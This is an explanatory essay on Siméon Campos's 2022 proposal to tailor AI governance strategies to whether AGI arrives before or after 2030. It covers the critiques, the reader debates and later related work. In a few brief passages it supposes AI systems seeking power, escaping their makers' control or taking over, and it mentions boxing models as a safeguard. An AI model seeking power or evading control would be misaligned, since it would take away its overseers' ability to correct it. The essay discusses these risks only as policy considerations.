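# Matching AI governance strategy to AGI timelines: Siméon Campos's 2022 proposal

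## What does the post claim, and what was it answering?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed definition sharper than that. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measurable one, under which a system counts as "competent" AGI once it performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, learning new skills included. Helen Toner, in the first post of her Substack newsletter, mostly writes "human-level AI" instead, because experts use "AGI" in such different ways that she finds it more confusing than helpful. (Toner is a former member of the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

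An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over years, say 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2045, though in conversation people tend to quote a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord defines it by consequences rather than by a type of machine, as the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Early dates used to need a lot of defending. Toner points to a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2036.

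AI governance means the rules, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. Much of the work is slow. A law can take years to pass and more years to have an effect, and a student recruited today may do their best work a decade from now. This raises the question of whether people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI should choose their projects based on how soon they expect it to arrive.

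Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), answered yes in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, published on 19 December 2022. He forecast how a world where AGI arrives before about 2030 would differ from one where it arrives later, and recommended different work for each. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), and on LessWrong, a related site with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

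Campos is the founder of SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, and earlier co-founded EffiSciences, which trains people in responsible AI, according to *Siméon Campos*, his profile on the OECD's AI site. The ideas in the post are his, but the first draft is not. He explained his views to Amber Dawn Ace, who wrote them up, and he then partly rewrote the result with Nicole Nohemi and Felicity Reddel. (Campos and Ace ended the post by offering the same service to anyone else with unwritten ideas.)

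A stored copy of the EA Forum version shows 110 points and 19 comments, eight of them replies by Campos. The praise was mostly for the post's clarity. One reader, from global development, said it had interested them in "this AGI stuff". Another, who works on safety in corporate governance, loved it and suspected that its subject was part of the reason. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* later listed it as relevant past work.

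### Brundage's case against timelines

Campos was replying to Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI for about four years (*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*). On 3 July 2022, in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, Brundage (2022) told readers of the EA Forum that they were probably putting too much effort into working out when AGI would arrive. Impressive new models that year, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model PaLM, had renewed debate about whether to expect AGI sooner. Brundage guessed that clever people had already spent dozens of person-years on the question, and possibly hundreds or thousands.

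He thought the work had some value but was bringing diminishing returns. Surveys of AI researchers, a book by Stuart Russell (co-author of the leading AI textbook) and a number of official reports had already made AGI within the century a respectable possibility. Anyone still unpersuaded was unlikely to be convinced by a slightly better survey, and governments do not wait for consensus before acting.

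Brundage had also found that a correct forecast could help less than one might expect. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at handling language and generating images between 2020 and 2022, and they were right. But being present at the time mattered more than knowing beforehand, because somebody still had to coordinate with other organisations, alert all the people who had ignored the forecasts, and examine each system for its particular risks, some of which he thinks nobody could have anticipated.

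Campos picked out Brundage's claim that, over a reasonable range of AGI timelines, the correct actions are "mostly insensitive to timeline variations". Brundage accepted that one should behave very differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away. His examples of what is needed across the reasonable range were better norms about which AI research to publish, more rigorous assessment of the risks of AI systems, more dialogue and coordination among the companies building them, competent and well-intentioned people in companies and governments, a start on serious regulation, and basic research on safety and policy. He thought all of these need to move as fast as possible whenever AGI arrives.

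Many of them also have two benefits. A careful risk assessment of a current system, for example, is useful in itself and gives the assessors practice for the next one. Similarly, he argues that existing models were already alarming enough in 2022 to persuade most open-minded listeners that AI risk deserved effort, so people could warn others about it without settling when AGI would come.

Brundage left a door open, and it is a useful one for understanding what Campos was trying to do. Among the things that would change his mind he listed realistic examples in which timelines within a reasonable range led to substantially different policy conclusions. He gave some ground in the comments too. A reader pointed out that a few very expensive projects, such as bankrolling a preferred AI lab, could swallow nearly all of the movement's money, and that the case for paying depends directly on how likely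 AGI is in the next ten years. Brundage agreed that such spending could be more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he had in mind. (He has since changed his mind about the value of forecasting.)

### Why 2030, and why choose at all

Campos thought Brundage made many good points but disagreed with him on one. He argued that timelines more than a couple of years apart call for different actions. He added in a footnote that a gap of a couple of years matters less when both dates are far off. For example, changing a forecast from 2027 to 2029 requires much more rethinking than changing it from 2060 to 2062.

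Campos chose 2030 as the dividing line because it is easy to remember and seemed a reasonable boundary between two planning problems, one with AGI about 5 to 10 years away and one with AGI 15 to 20 years away or more. Counted from December 2022, the nearer range runs from about 2027 to 2032 and the further one begins around 2037, so the two ranges don't meet at 2030 but leave a gap of several years. Campos also offered a looser reading that avoids this problem, in which the sooner you expect AGI, the more likely his points about the pre-2030 world are to hold, and vice versa. That reading seems better because it treats timelines as a continuum and doesn't require a sharp change in 2030.

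Campos argued for prioritizing because few people have the talent for this work and each has only one career. Without trade-offs, he conceded, people could carry out nearly all the proposals at once. His disagreement with Brundage is therefore narrower than it first looks. Brundage listed things worth doing on any timeline, while Campos asked which worthwhile things should come first. Most of his claims are that a given kind of work is more promising on one timeline than on the other. They could both be right if every item on Brundage's list deserves some effort and the best order still depends on when AGI arrives. They do disagree about how much the order changes, but Brundage's list does little to settle that, since he wants everything on it done as quickly as possible and does not rank the items.

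Campos attached a percentage to nearly every claim to show readers how sure he was. He warned that these percentages have "low resilience", meaning that new evidence could easily shift them. He expected to revise a significant portion of his claims as feedback and new information came in, because AI governance is complicated and he might have missed something. He said he wrote the post because few people seemed to have thought about the issue in detail.

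### The seven forecasts

The forecasts are best read as conditional. The 85% in the first row of the table below is Campos's confidence that an existing contender will build AGI if anyone builds it before 2030. He gives no probability that AGI will be built by then, although he told a commenter that his own timelines were fairly short. The post's eighth expectation is that the best strategies before 2030 will have more variance (75%). It concerns how much risk to accept rather than what the world will look like.

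| If AGI arrives | Forecast | Probability | Campos's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | It comes from an organisation already trying to build it | 85% | Large models depend on expertise and in-house tricks that a newcomer cannot gather in a couple of years |
| Before 2030 | Compute is still centralised | 60% | Chip factories, machines and research cost so much that few firms can enter |
| Before 2030 | National policy has no strong positive effect | 70% | Politicians follow public opinion, which probably needs more than seven years to shift far enough |
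| After 2030 | Some governments are in the race | 80% | They will realise how powerful AGI is and have time to catch up |
| After 2030 | More companies are in the race | 90% | Many entered in 2022 alone; more than 50 by 2030 seems plausible |
| After 2030 | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 | 85% | It lags but is progressing quickly, and will try harder than ever to make its own chips |
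| After 2030 | There are more compute suppliers | 90% | Everybody can now see how important compute is, so new firms will enter despite the cost |

Campos counted fewer than 15 serious contenders to build AGI in 2022. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind (Google's AI lab) were the likeliest to get there first, because others would struggle to match their experience within seven years. He ranked the American technology giants next and recent start-ups, such as Adept, Inflection, Cohere, Character and Keen Technologies, last. He recognised that experienced staff can leave and start rivals, as senior people from the leading labs had done with Adept and Cohere. He thought such firms fairly likely to reach the frontier in at least one branch of the field, but doubted that most of them would have the computing power and money to go further. The ranking mattered to him because he judged OpenAI and DeepMind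 more concerned about safety than, for example, Meta or Amazon. If AGI came soon, it would probably come from companies whose leaders had at least publicly committed themselves to safety.

"Compute" means computing power and, in practice, the specialised chips that supply it. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring those chips. Brundage's argument for it is that an authority can detect, count and withhold hardware, unlike software or data, and that very few firms make the chips. Campos's example is encouraging suppliers to build safety mechanisms into the chips, which is easier with a handful of suppliers than with dozens. He therefore treats centralised compute as an opportunity. It was also his least certain forecast, at 60%.

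The matching forecast for the later world is about the number of suppliers, which Campos defines as firms with more than 1% of the market in which they operate, not about how many chips they make. A higher count doesn't rule out concentration. If one company had 85% of a market and ten others had 1.5% each, all eleven would count as suppliers, but a regulator could still cover most of the market by dealing with the largest. Campos sets no comparable threshold for "centralised", which makes the 60% harder to check than the 90%.

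His forecast about national policy depends even more on the word "strong", by which he means the kind of measures that would force AI labs to "airgap and box" their best models during training, keeping them on machines with no outside connection and confining what they can do. A government could require safety reports, incident notices and published risk plans and still fall well short of that standard. In the comments, Campos defined the category a little more broadly, including any rule that requires every model's training to follow set procedures or include set tests. He argued that regulation has to be about this strong to reduce the risk of catastrophe at all.

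The word "positive" also matters to the claim, and it seems to have been added later. A copy of the table in an online bibliography, filed under Campos (2022), *AGI timelines in governance*, has only "won't have strong effects". If a government spent a fortune on speeding up its national AI champion, that would be a strong effect. It would refute the bibliography's version, but it would refute the final version only if the result turned out well.

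Campos based the 70% on the reasoning that advocates must first raise awareness and voters must then care before politicians will take notice. He thought this mattered most in the United States, whose participation he considered indispensable for most policies that could make a real difference. He expected the US government to act on catastrophic risk only with strong public support, and he thought a large enough shift in opinion would probably take longer than the seven years from the end of 2022 to the start of 2030. He offers no historical case for that figure. He also assumes that campaigners have to persuade the public, though a sudden advance in AI or a bad accident might change opinion much faster.

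Campos thinks that with more time, governments, especially their national defence organisations, would become competitors. He does not define being "in the race", but his explanation is about states trying to build AGI themselves, not just funding or regulating the companies that do.

China's 85% is for a comparison between the two worlds, which would hold even if China's chance of leading were 2% before 2030 and 6% after. Campos gave a 35% chance that China would catch up with Western companies by 2035. He thought that American export controls on advanced chips, then new, might have made catching up a lot harder. Even a modest chance worried him, because he believed that Chinese developers did not care much about safety at the time and that the people who did care, mostly in the West, had little influence in China.

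## Which strategies does it assign to each period, and what did readers dispute?

Campos recommended eight strategies, five if AGI arrives before 2030 and three if it arrives later. The percentages below are his confidence that a strategy is more promising in the period he assigned it to than in the other, not the chance that it will work.

| If AGI arrives | Strategy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
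| Before 2030 | Promote a security mindset in the companies now building AI | 85% |
| Before 2030 | Focus on corporate governance | 75% |
| Before 2030 | Aim outreach at senior researchers and highly motivated young people | 80% |
| Before 2030 | Avoid publicising AGI risk to the general public | 60% |
| Before 2030 | Beware of large-scale coordination efforts | 80% |
| After 2030 | Focus on general community building | 90% |
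| After 2030 | Build an AI safety community in China | 80% |
| After 2030 | Coordinate with national governments | 65% |

### Working on the companies

Campos seems to use "security mindset" to mean a habit of expecting AI to go badly wrong and preparing for it, though he does not define the term. He wanted people to encourage this habit among developers so that developers would choose to make AGI less dangerous. He called it a huge win whenever a researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain (another Google AI lab) started taking the risks seriously. Such a researcher would probably work more on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and less on making models more powerful. If their lab then built the first AGI, it would be more likely to be aligned.

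This follows from his forecast that any AGI built before 2030 will come from one of fewer than 15 existing contenders. An advocate can approach that many companies individually and ask each to set up an alignment team or better fund the one it has. With 50 companies, the same effort would reach a smaller share of them, and agreement would be harder to get.

He made a similar case for corporate governance, meaning work on how AI companies run themselves. He expected governments to be competitors too after 2030, and influence over companies would not reach them. He also thought that the governance teams at some leading labs were sincerely worried about AGI and that outsiders could help by giving them tools and ideas.

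A reader on LessWrong doubted that this would achieve much, arguing that companies seldom restrain themselves at real cost just because campaigners ask politely. The reader thought they do it when a powerful state makes it a condition of selling in its market or threatens them with fines and prison. Asking might work on a rich lab that doesn't have to show a profit, but the reader wondered how long any lab would stay in that position. With an ordinary start-up, the reader thought asking was hopeless. The reader was also less sure than Campos that OpenAI and DeepMind were far enough ahead for start-ups not to matter.

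Campos called these good points, particularly the one about start-ups. He replied that if building bigger models is enough to reach AGI, smaller firms are also a worry, and some could become serious contenders. This concession weakens his case, because his strategy works best when the companies that matter are few and already known. He did not explain why a company would accept a serious burden that no law imposes.

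The two also disagreed about how people were already distributed. Campos thought too many were working on national policy and too few on corporate governance, while his critic thought effective altruists were neglecting national policy. Campos asked whether anyone had a map of who did what, and the critic knew of no good one. Neither had any numbers, although the distribution matters a good deal for advice about where the next person should work.

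Less than a year later, Campos had largely come to agree with his critic. He was writing about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause development once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, again writing as simeon_c (2023), he said that, given labs' track record, he did not expect them to adopt ambitious versions unless governments intervened. He also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue with a dangerous system if it fears that worse companies will otherwise get ahead. Every company could use this clause, because none thinks of itself as the bad one. He suggested that labs instead promise to follow sufficient safety measures on condition that every other large lab did the same, with reliable enforcement and government approval.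 *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, written by an advocate of such policies, likewise says that voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation.

The LessWrong objection is sound against corporate governance as an alternative to law. It is weaker against the security-mindset strategy, because one researcher can move to safety work without the whole company accepting a loss.

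Timelines came up again in the replies to the 2023 post. A commenter, evhub, argued that putting scaling policies into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to legislate. In evhub's reading, simeon_c disagreed mainly because he expected AGI too soon for a second round of legislation.

### Whom to recruit

For short timelines, Campos wanted recruiters to look for people who could contribute within a few years. He guessed that over the next five years, a senior researcher who starts caring about AI safety is worth at least ten times as much as a junior one. He admitted that senior researchers are much harder to win over but didn't estimate how much harder, and his advice depends on that. If persuading one professor took as much effort as persuading 20 students, the students would be the better choice even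 if the professor were worth ten times as much as each of them.

He thought motivation was probably the most important factor in how quickly young people could start, though talent matters too. He expected much less from undergraduates who want to finish a standard course of study before working on the problem.

On long timelines, recruiting those same undergraduates becomes one of the best investments. A student recruited now may do their greatest work many years later, and good community builders also recruit other community builders. If each one found and trained another every four years, and the newcomers did the same, one person would become two after four years and 32 after twenty. Campos doesn't give these figures, but he has this kind of growth in mind when he says that a single community builder might be responsible for many new researchers in 20 years. He also thought more PhD students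 would help establish AI safety as a recognised academic subject.

Campos was more confident in this recommendation than in the others, and Delaney also assigns community growth to medium to long timelines. The most practical complaint came from a newcomer on LessWrong who had found stable, full-time field-building jobs very hard to get, which is a problem for a plan that depends on keeping people for twenty years.

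Campos based the strategy of building a safety community in China on the forecast that China is more likely to lead if AGI comes late. He recommended contacting Chinese AI researchers and developers, after taking advice from people who had already done so. He warned against presenting AI governance as a contest between the United States and China, because Chinese developers might then see safety as something domineering Americans were trying to impose on them.

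One LessWrong reader asked why Campos was confident that China would be well ahead of the West in seven years, when the West had the best universities and economic centres. Campos replied that he was claiming only that China was more likely to lead later than it was then, and he repeated his estimate of a 35% chance that it would catch up by 2035. That answers the question as asked, but his further explanation is much weaker. He offered no evidence for his sweeping claim that China had been better than the United States at optimising almost everything, thanks to centralisation and less concern for human rights. The strategy doesn't depend on that claim, because if there is a one-in-three chance that Chinese developers will catch up, it is worth knowing some of them.

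### Whether to warn the public

Campos was least confident about his advice to avoid publicising AGI risk. He reasoned that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, so a campaign meant to alarm governments might instead attract them to AI. He thought that governments and their defence organisations had a worrying record of disregarding the dangers of powerful technologies. On longer timelines they would learn of AGI's power anyway, so publicising the risk would do less harm.

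Campos said the advice holds only while governments know little about AGI. Once they are discussing it, he thought talking about the risk of accidents was probably a good strategy.

Karl von Wendt, a novelist who warned readers that his forthcoming book about AGI risk might bias him, strongly disagreed. He quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whichever nation leads in AI will rule the world. To von Wendt, this suggested that anyone able to help build AGI was already trying, so publicity would change little in that respect. He thought silence did harm, because people dismissed a danger they knew only from science fiction and a few odd people, much as they had dismissed climate change some decades ago. If most people came to see strong AI as a threat to their children, he argued, the engineers building it would no longer be seen as heroes and might start to see themselves differently.

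Campos thought von Wendt was wrong about how much governments knew. He said that politicians and executives who talked about AI usually meant older or narrower techniques, and he estimated a roughly 60% chance that Putin did not have AGI in mind. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, put the chance above 90%. He pointed out that Putin was encouraging a group of schoolchildren to take up science and had praised other technologies in similar terms.

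Campos believed that the most expensive training runs cost no more than about $200 million, and that even the French government could put $50 billion into AGI, enough for 250 such runs. He gave even odds that France would already be racing to build AGI if President Emmanuel Macron deeply understood what it would change.

As a compromise, he proposed warning scientists and engineers but not the public. He argued that people at the San Francisco labs care about their peers' opinions and very little about anyone else's. Von Wendt doubted that a warning could reach only scientists and engineers, because journalists read scientific papers and publish simplified versions. Popular books on the danger were also already on sale.

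Campos made his strongest argument in his last reply. A country persuaded that AGI is dangerous may conclude that it must build a safe one before China finishes a bad one. He thought this reaction most likely if people mainly worry about misuse, which is easier to understand than an accident. Even leaders who accept that AGI could escape its makers' control might race, believing they would be more careful than their rivals.

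Campos had the stronger argument about what governments knew in 2022, since Putin's remark is poor evidence of a race to AGI. But von Wendt was closer to right about what to do. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks before the post appeared, and by 27 December Campos thought it quite plausible that ChatGPT and the products of 2023 would make almost everyone who mattered aware of AGI. Under the condition he had set, his advice would then no longer apply.

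Campos expected no strong national policy before 2030, largely because public opinion would not change in time, but he also advised the people who might change it to keep quiet, which to some extent helps make his forecast true. A LessWrong reader expected fear of AI to spread anyway, after a disaster or the arrival of a frighteningly capable system, and thought that unprepared governments would then make worse policy. Campos basically agreed that if fear did spread, it would be good to be in a position to shape the regulation, but he still thought companies were easier to influence.

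He had urged von Wendt to talk to people in industry and policy before publishing the novel, warning that such a book could substantially raise the chance of catastrophe. Von Wendt said he would publish it but doubted it would have much effect. He later announced the English version, *VIRTUA*, under his pen name, Karl Olsberg, and thanked readers for comments that had improved it. The novel is set at a company in a global race to build the first AGI.

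### What governments can do

Campos's advice to beware of large-scale coordination still allows for such efforts. He meant that anyone whose plan for a pre-2030 world needs many organisations to agree should start building the coalition at once, so they can begin carrying out the plan within the next few years, and should perhaps prefer partners that move quickly.

Campos put work with national governments in the later period because he expected them to be more interested in AGI by then, and possibly to be building it. People could gain influence by becoming civil servants, politicians or recognised experts. He was unsure how well rules with audits and penalties would work. Standards and audits take years to set up, so they suit the later period better. But if China were leading by then, enforcement would depend heavily on the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow EU rules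 to sell in Europe. He did not think this effect was very reliable.

One LessWrong reader expected governments to be just as slow and stupid in 2040, and imagined an AI bill that sent half its money to artists who had lost work to image generators. Campos answered that a government could matter without being clever, by giving the leading labs more money. He thought it very unlikely that every government would fail to find a passable way to spend money on AGI. This is a good defence of his forecast that some governments will join the race, but a weaker argument for working with them on safety, because a government that can only provide money would mostly speed up AGI development.

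Belfield's objection was about the earlier period. He agreed that a government programme on the scale of the Apollo Project was less likely before 2030, but said that states could also fund, regulate and direct private work. He compared AI with cyber weapons, where people in the late 1990s and 2000s expected the private sector to lead. Companies and criminals do much of the work, but the major states fund and direct much of it and were behind the largest attacks, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. He recommended Jade Leung's thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Leung predicted that states would become more willing and able to control AI, using tools such as export controls, and that AI firms would face more pressure to serve national security.

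Campos liked the comparison but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. He thought more state money would by default help labs build powerful systems faster, so he was wary of encouraging governments to think about AGI at all. He said he would accept that a significant share of effort should go into national policy, at least in Britain and the United States, to prevent really bad decisions, if Belfield thought it more than 50% likely that by 2030 some government would spend over $1 billion in a single year on a joint project with a lab to speed up AGI research.

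Belfield replied that he would probably be above 50% on meaningful public-private collaboration if AI came closer to a substantial leap in capabilities, though he doubted that this would happen by 2030. Campos asked which specific event Belfield would expect in that case, and offered to bet on it if they disagreed. But Campos's pre-2030 advice assumes that AGI arrives before 2030, so Belfield's condition would be met. Belfield's answer therefore comes close to passing the test. He hadn't committed to the $1 billion figure, but Campos had good reason to give governments more weight in his pre-2030 plan, if only as something to guard against.

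Campos thought that only strong regulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he asked for an example of a softer rule that would help. Belfield offered the EU's draft AI Act. He said it already proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which would require companies to test their models for safety before releasing them.

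This overstated the draft. According to the Council of the EU's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), published two weeks before the exchange, certain requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that a developer might build into a high-risk product. The requirements would not apply directly; a later legal act would specify how to apply them, after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council also excluded military uses and systems used only for research and development.

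Belfield was more right about where the law was going. Providers of the most advanced models have had binding duties since August 2025, and *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of global turnover among the European Commission's powers. Campos had accepted that the EU might do something ambitious, but he doubted that the United States would copy it or that EU enforcement would remove the worst risks from American and British companies.

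Campos expected national AI rules to be weak because AI would attract public attention. He argued that officials can be fairly ambitious when the public is not paying attention to a subject, but that once many people care about it, governments do the least that will satisfy voters and other interested parties. This seems to conflict with the post, where he treats public concern as a condition for strong measures. Both could be true if a little attention produces token measures and overwhelming concern produces real ones, but he did not argue that.

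Another LessWrong reader pointed out that policy can change quickly, for example after incidents in which AI systems seek power. The reader argued that unless AI goes from modest to overwhelming within weeks, governments will be important just before AGI arrives and will need good advisers already in place. Campos replied that he had considered lowering his 70% estimate but decided that a 30% chance of strong effects was already a lot. He added that he wanted people to put more effort into companies, not to abandon national policy. That position is more defensible than the one his table suggests, and closer to his critics' views. In 2026, Delaney gave company work a similar place on very short timelines but thought US government policy mattered on nearly all timelines.

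### Compute needs governments too

Campos thought there would be room for compute governance before 2030 because he expected a few suppliers to still dominate. A LessWrong reader replied that the post's example, safety mechanisms built into chips, would take too long. Somebody would have to develop the mechanisms and persuade governments to require them. Manufacturers would then have to put them into new chips, and it would take several more years for those chips to make up most of the world's computing power. The reader also pointed out that compute governance probably requires government action, which is in tension with Campos's low expectations of national policy.

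Campos agreed that anything that required substantial hardware changes would probably take a long time, but said that monitoring large training runs would not need special chips. He was right about that. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting a set threshold of computing power. But this duty exists because legislators passed a law, which supports the reader's second point.

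Campos conceded only that some governments might be involved. He thought international coordination differed from national policy because it depends on changing the position of a couple of people in each government. If so few officials can commit a country to rules on computing power, it is harder to rule out a role for governments before 2030. Otherwise, compute governance needs the slow political process he thought would come too late.

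## Should anyone plan around one arrival date?

Campos expected the best strategies before 2030 to have more variance, meaning a wider spread of possible results, including bad ones. People with little time can't try many approaches before choosing one or wait for slow, safe plans to work. He wanted them to start sooner, tolerate more risk of harm and accept that they may have missed the best option. He thought this was one of the most important ways timelines affect strategy, especially for funders.

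In Campos's main example, a funder is sure that a certain organisation should exist, but the people offering to found it are good rather than ideal. Campos would most likely wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is coming after 2030, but probably not if it is coming before then.

### A spread of dates

A commenter on the EA Forum, alexrjl, objected that the post treats timelines as single dates. People quote the median and argue as if it were the whole forecast. Moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points. So alexrjl preferred to ask which strategies will have helped if AGI arrives in 2030.

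alexrjl worried most about high-variance strategies, because they tend to look good only to people who are far too sure of the date. On a more balanced view of timelines, even one with an early median, the gains if AGI comes soon usually don't outweigh the expected losses if it doesn't. alexrjl also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. If nine funders think a new organisation would do harm and a tenth disagrees, the organisation still gets funded.

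Some invented numbers help to separate what is right in each position. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives before 2030, and suppose the funder's two choices are worth the following:

| Choice | AGI before 2030 | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the imperfect founders now | 6 | 4 |
| Wait for better founders | 1 | 8 |

Funding now is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Waiting is worth *p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 7*p*. Funding now is better when *p* is above 4/9, about 44%. But a weak organisation with many years ahead of it might do damage, for example by giving governments bad advice. If funding now is worth −2 in the later case instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 67%.

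This calculation doesn't use the median. A funder whose estimate rises from 50% to 55% has no reason to change course in either version. Near the threshold, the choices are worth almost the same, so a small error in *p* matters little, which supports alexrjl's view.

The example also illustrates variance poorly. With the first set of numbers, waiting is the riskier choice because it yields either 1 or 8, while funding now yields 6 or 4. Funding now has the wider spread only when the organisation might do harm, and then the funder needs to be much surer that AGI is close to justify it. Campos made a decent case for being less choosy when time is short, but a much weaker one for risking real damage.

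In his reply, Campos agreed that the movement as a whole should consider the full distribution of arrival dates. He wanted funders to hedge by paying for things that matter if AGI comes late, such as safety work in China. He thought hedging demanded too much of individuals, and even of organisations, which should pick a date and aim to have solved their part of the problem by then. He still suspected that funders were too cautious, because in nearly every other field it is better to wait two years for better founders. He accepted that his advice to seek more variance was not good for everyone, but he had included it because he thought people in AI governance were too averse to risk.

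Campos is right that one person can't hedge the way a large funder can. But planning around a range of dates, weighted by probability, need not take much work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord does it in a few lines when considering whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who took Campos's advice and planned for a date three years away would have ruled the book out.

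Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a wide probability distribution over arrival dates. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own view is right, and many of them are very unsure themselves. His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known believers in short timelines. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the likeliest single year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. By American presidential term, his probabilities are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

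Kokotajlo's estimated chance of AGI before 2030 is therefore between 28% and 50%. The 44% threshold in the founder example falls inside that range, so even he might wait for better founders. If the weaker founders could do harm, the threshold rises to 67%, well above his range, and he would wait. Ord, whose median is 2038, would wait in both cases.

Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks people already working on AI risk hedge strongly and may have begun to bet, though he admits he doesn't know how their effort is distributed. One reader of his essay disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment on a short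 timeline.

### How much better?

The founder example requires payoffs, which Campos's strategy percentages don't provide. Misha Yagudin, another EA Forum commenter, said he was quite confused about what the percentages meant. An instruction such as "build the AI safety community in China" can't be true or false, so giving it a probability is odd. Campos pointed him to the footnote that defines the percentages. Yagudin replied that the definition left out the useful part, which is how much more promising a strategy is on one timeline than on the other.

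The most serious problem with the strategy table is that its percentages show how sure Campos was about the direction of an effect, not how large the effect is, so they can't be used to rank strategies by how much timelines matter. Campos was 90% confident that general community building is better suited to long timelines, but it could be ten times as valuable there or only 5% more valuable. He was 65% confident about coordinating with national governments, where the difference could easily be larger.

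Campos said he had hesitated between giving vague probabilities and giving none. He gave vague ones to show readers how confident he was and to make it easier to disagree with him, but he recognised they looked more rigorous than they were. A LessWrong reader who had found the post overconfident said the footnote explaining the percentages clarified a lot, and advised him to move it to the top.

Another LessWrong reader liked the approach but wanted three periods, with AGI 1 to 5, 5 to 10 or 10 to 20 years away. Counted from December 2022, these end in 2027, 2032 and 2042. This is an improvement, because someone with two years left shouldn't plan like someone with seven, and Campos puts both in the pre-2030 world. The reader also wanted to separate cases where AGI needs a big lab's computing power and data from cases where a small group gets there through a lucky breakthrough. That distinction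 matters because Campos's advice to work on a few known companies would do little about an unknown group.

### Money and urgency

Carl Shulman was the reader who got Brundage to concede that very expensive projects can depend on timelines. He reasoned that if a project helps only if AGI comes within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much for a given result. To use invented figures, suppose a funder would pay $10 billion for such a result if early AGI were certain. The result is then worth up to $1 billion at a 10% chance and up to $2 billion at 20%. Going from 10% to 14% raises the justified budget by 40%, so a shift of a few points can matter a good deal for such projects, which makes them an exception to alexrjl's argument.

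Shulman thought AI labs and chip production could each absorb tens of billions of dollars a year, and American political campaigns billions. AGI timelines also affect funding decisions outside AI, because funders compare projects such as better protective equipment for pandemics with what the same money could do about AI. Another comment pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage thought funding a preferred lab could make sense on longer timelines too.

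He later changed his mind about the uses of forecasting for a different reason. He had come to think that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. He compared this with the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. But in the same passage he repeated his old argument that many policy actions are fairly independent of the exact timeline, and he did not say that Campos had been right about the actions.

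In practice, Brundage's advice moved towards Campos's position. In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, written the day OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he called it almost certain that companies would build AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He told readers to help within months rather than plan to have an impact several years later. He also wanted fundamental policy research to concentrate on what happens after superhuman AI exists, because there was no time for thousands more papers on the steps before it. The measures he listed, including regulation and a better safety culture in companies, look much like those of 2022, but he now put security first, arguing that nobody can govern an AI system that thieves can copy. Campos had argued that timelines should affect priorities in this way.

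Ord warns, however, that when advocates name a year to convey urgency and it passes quietly, people will dismiss them and perhaps everyone associated with them. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

### Three scenarios and an estimate

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most detailed later attempt to say how much timelines matter. They separate the probability of a scenario from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that scenario happens. In their three scenarios, AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

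In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs very likely reaches AGI first. Progress after that is fast and comes mostly from software, which makes it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive lead. Outside the software industry, the world looks much as it did when the scenario was written. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's labs, and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after full automation is probably slower.

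They think investing in today's leading AI companies and making detailed plans around existing safety techniques suit the 2027 scenario best. Outreach to school and university students is more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045. So is backing politicians for junior offices, since they need years to reach senior ones. Building a safety community in China is also more valuable if AGI arrives later, a view Campos shares.

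The note's main contribution is its analysis of how valuable the future would be if AI doesn't take over. The value of work to prevent a takeover is the amount by which it reduces the risk, multiplied by the value of a future without one. The value of that future may also depend on when AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated it by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, assuming that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best possible future.

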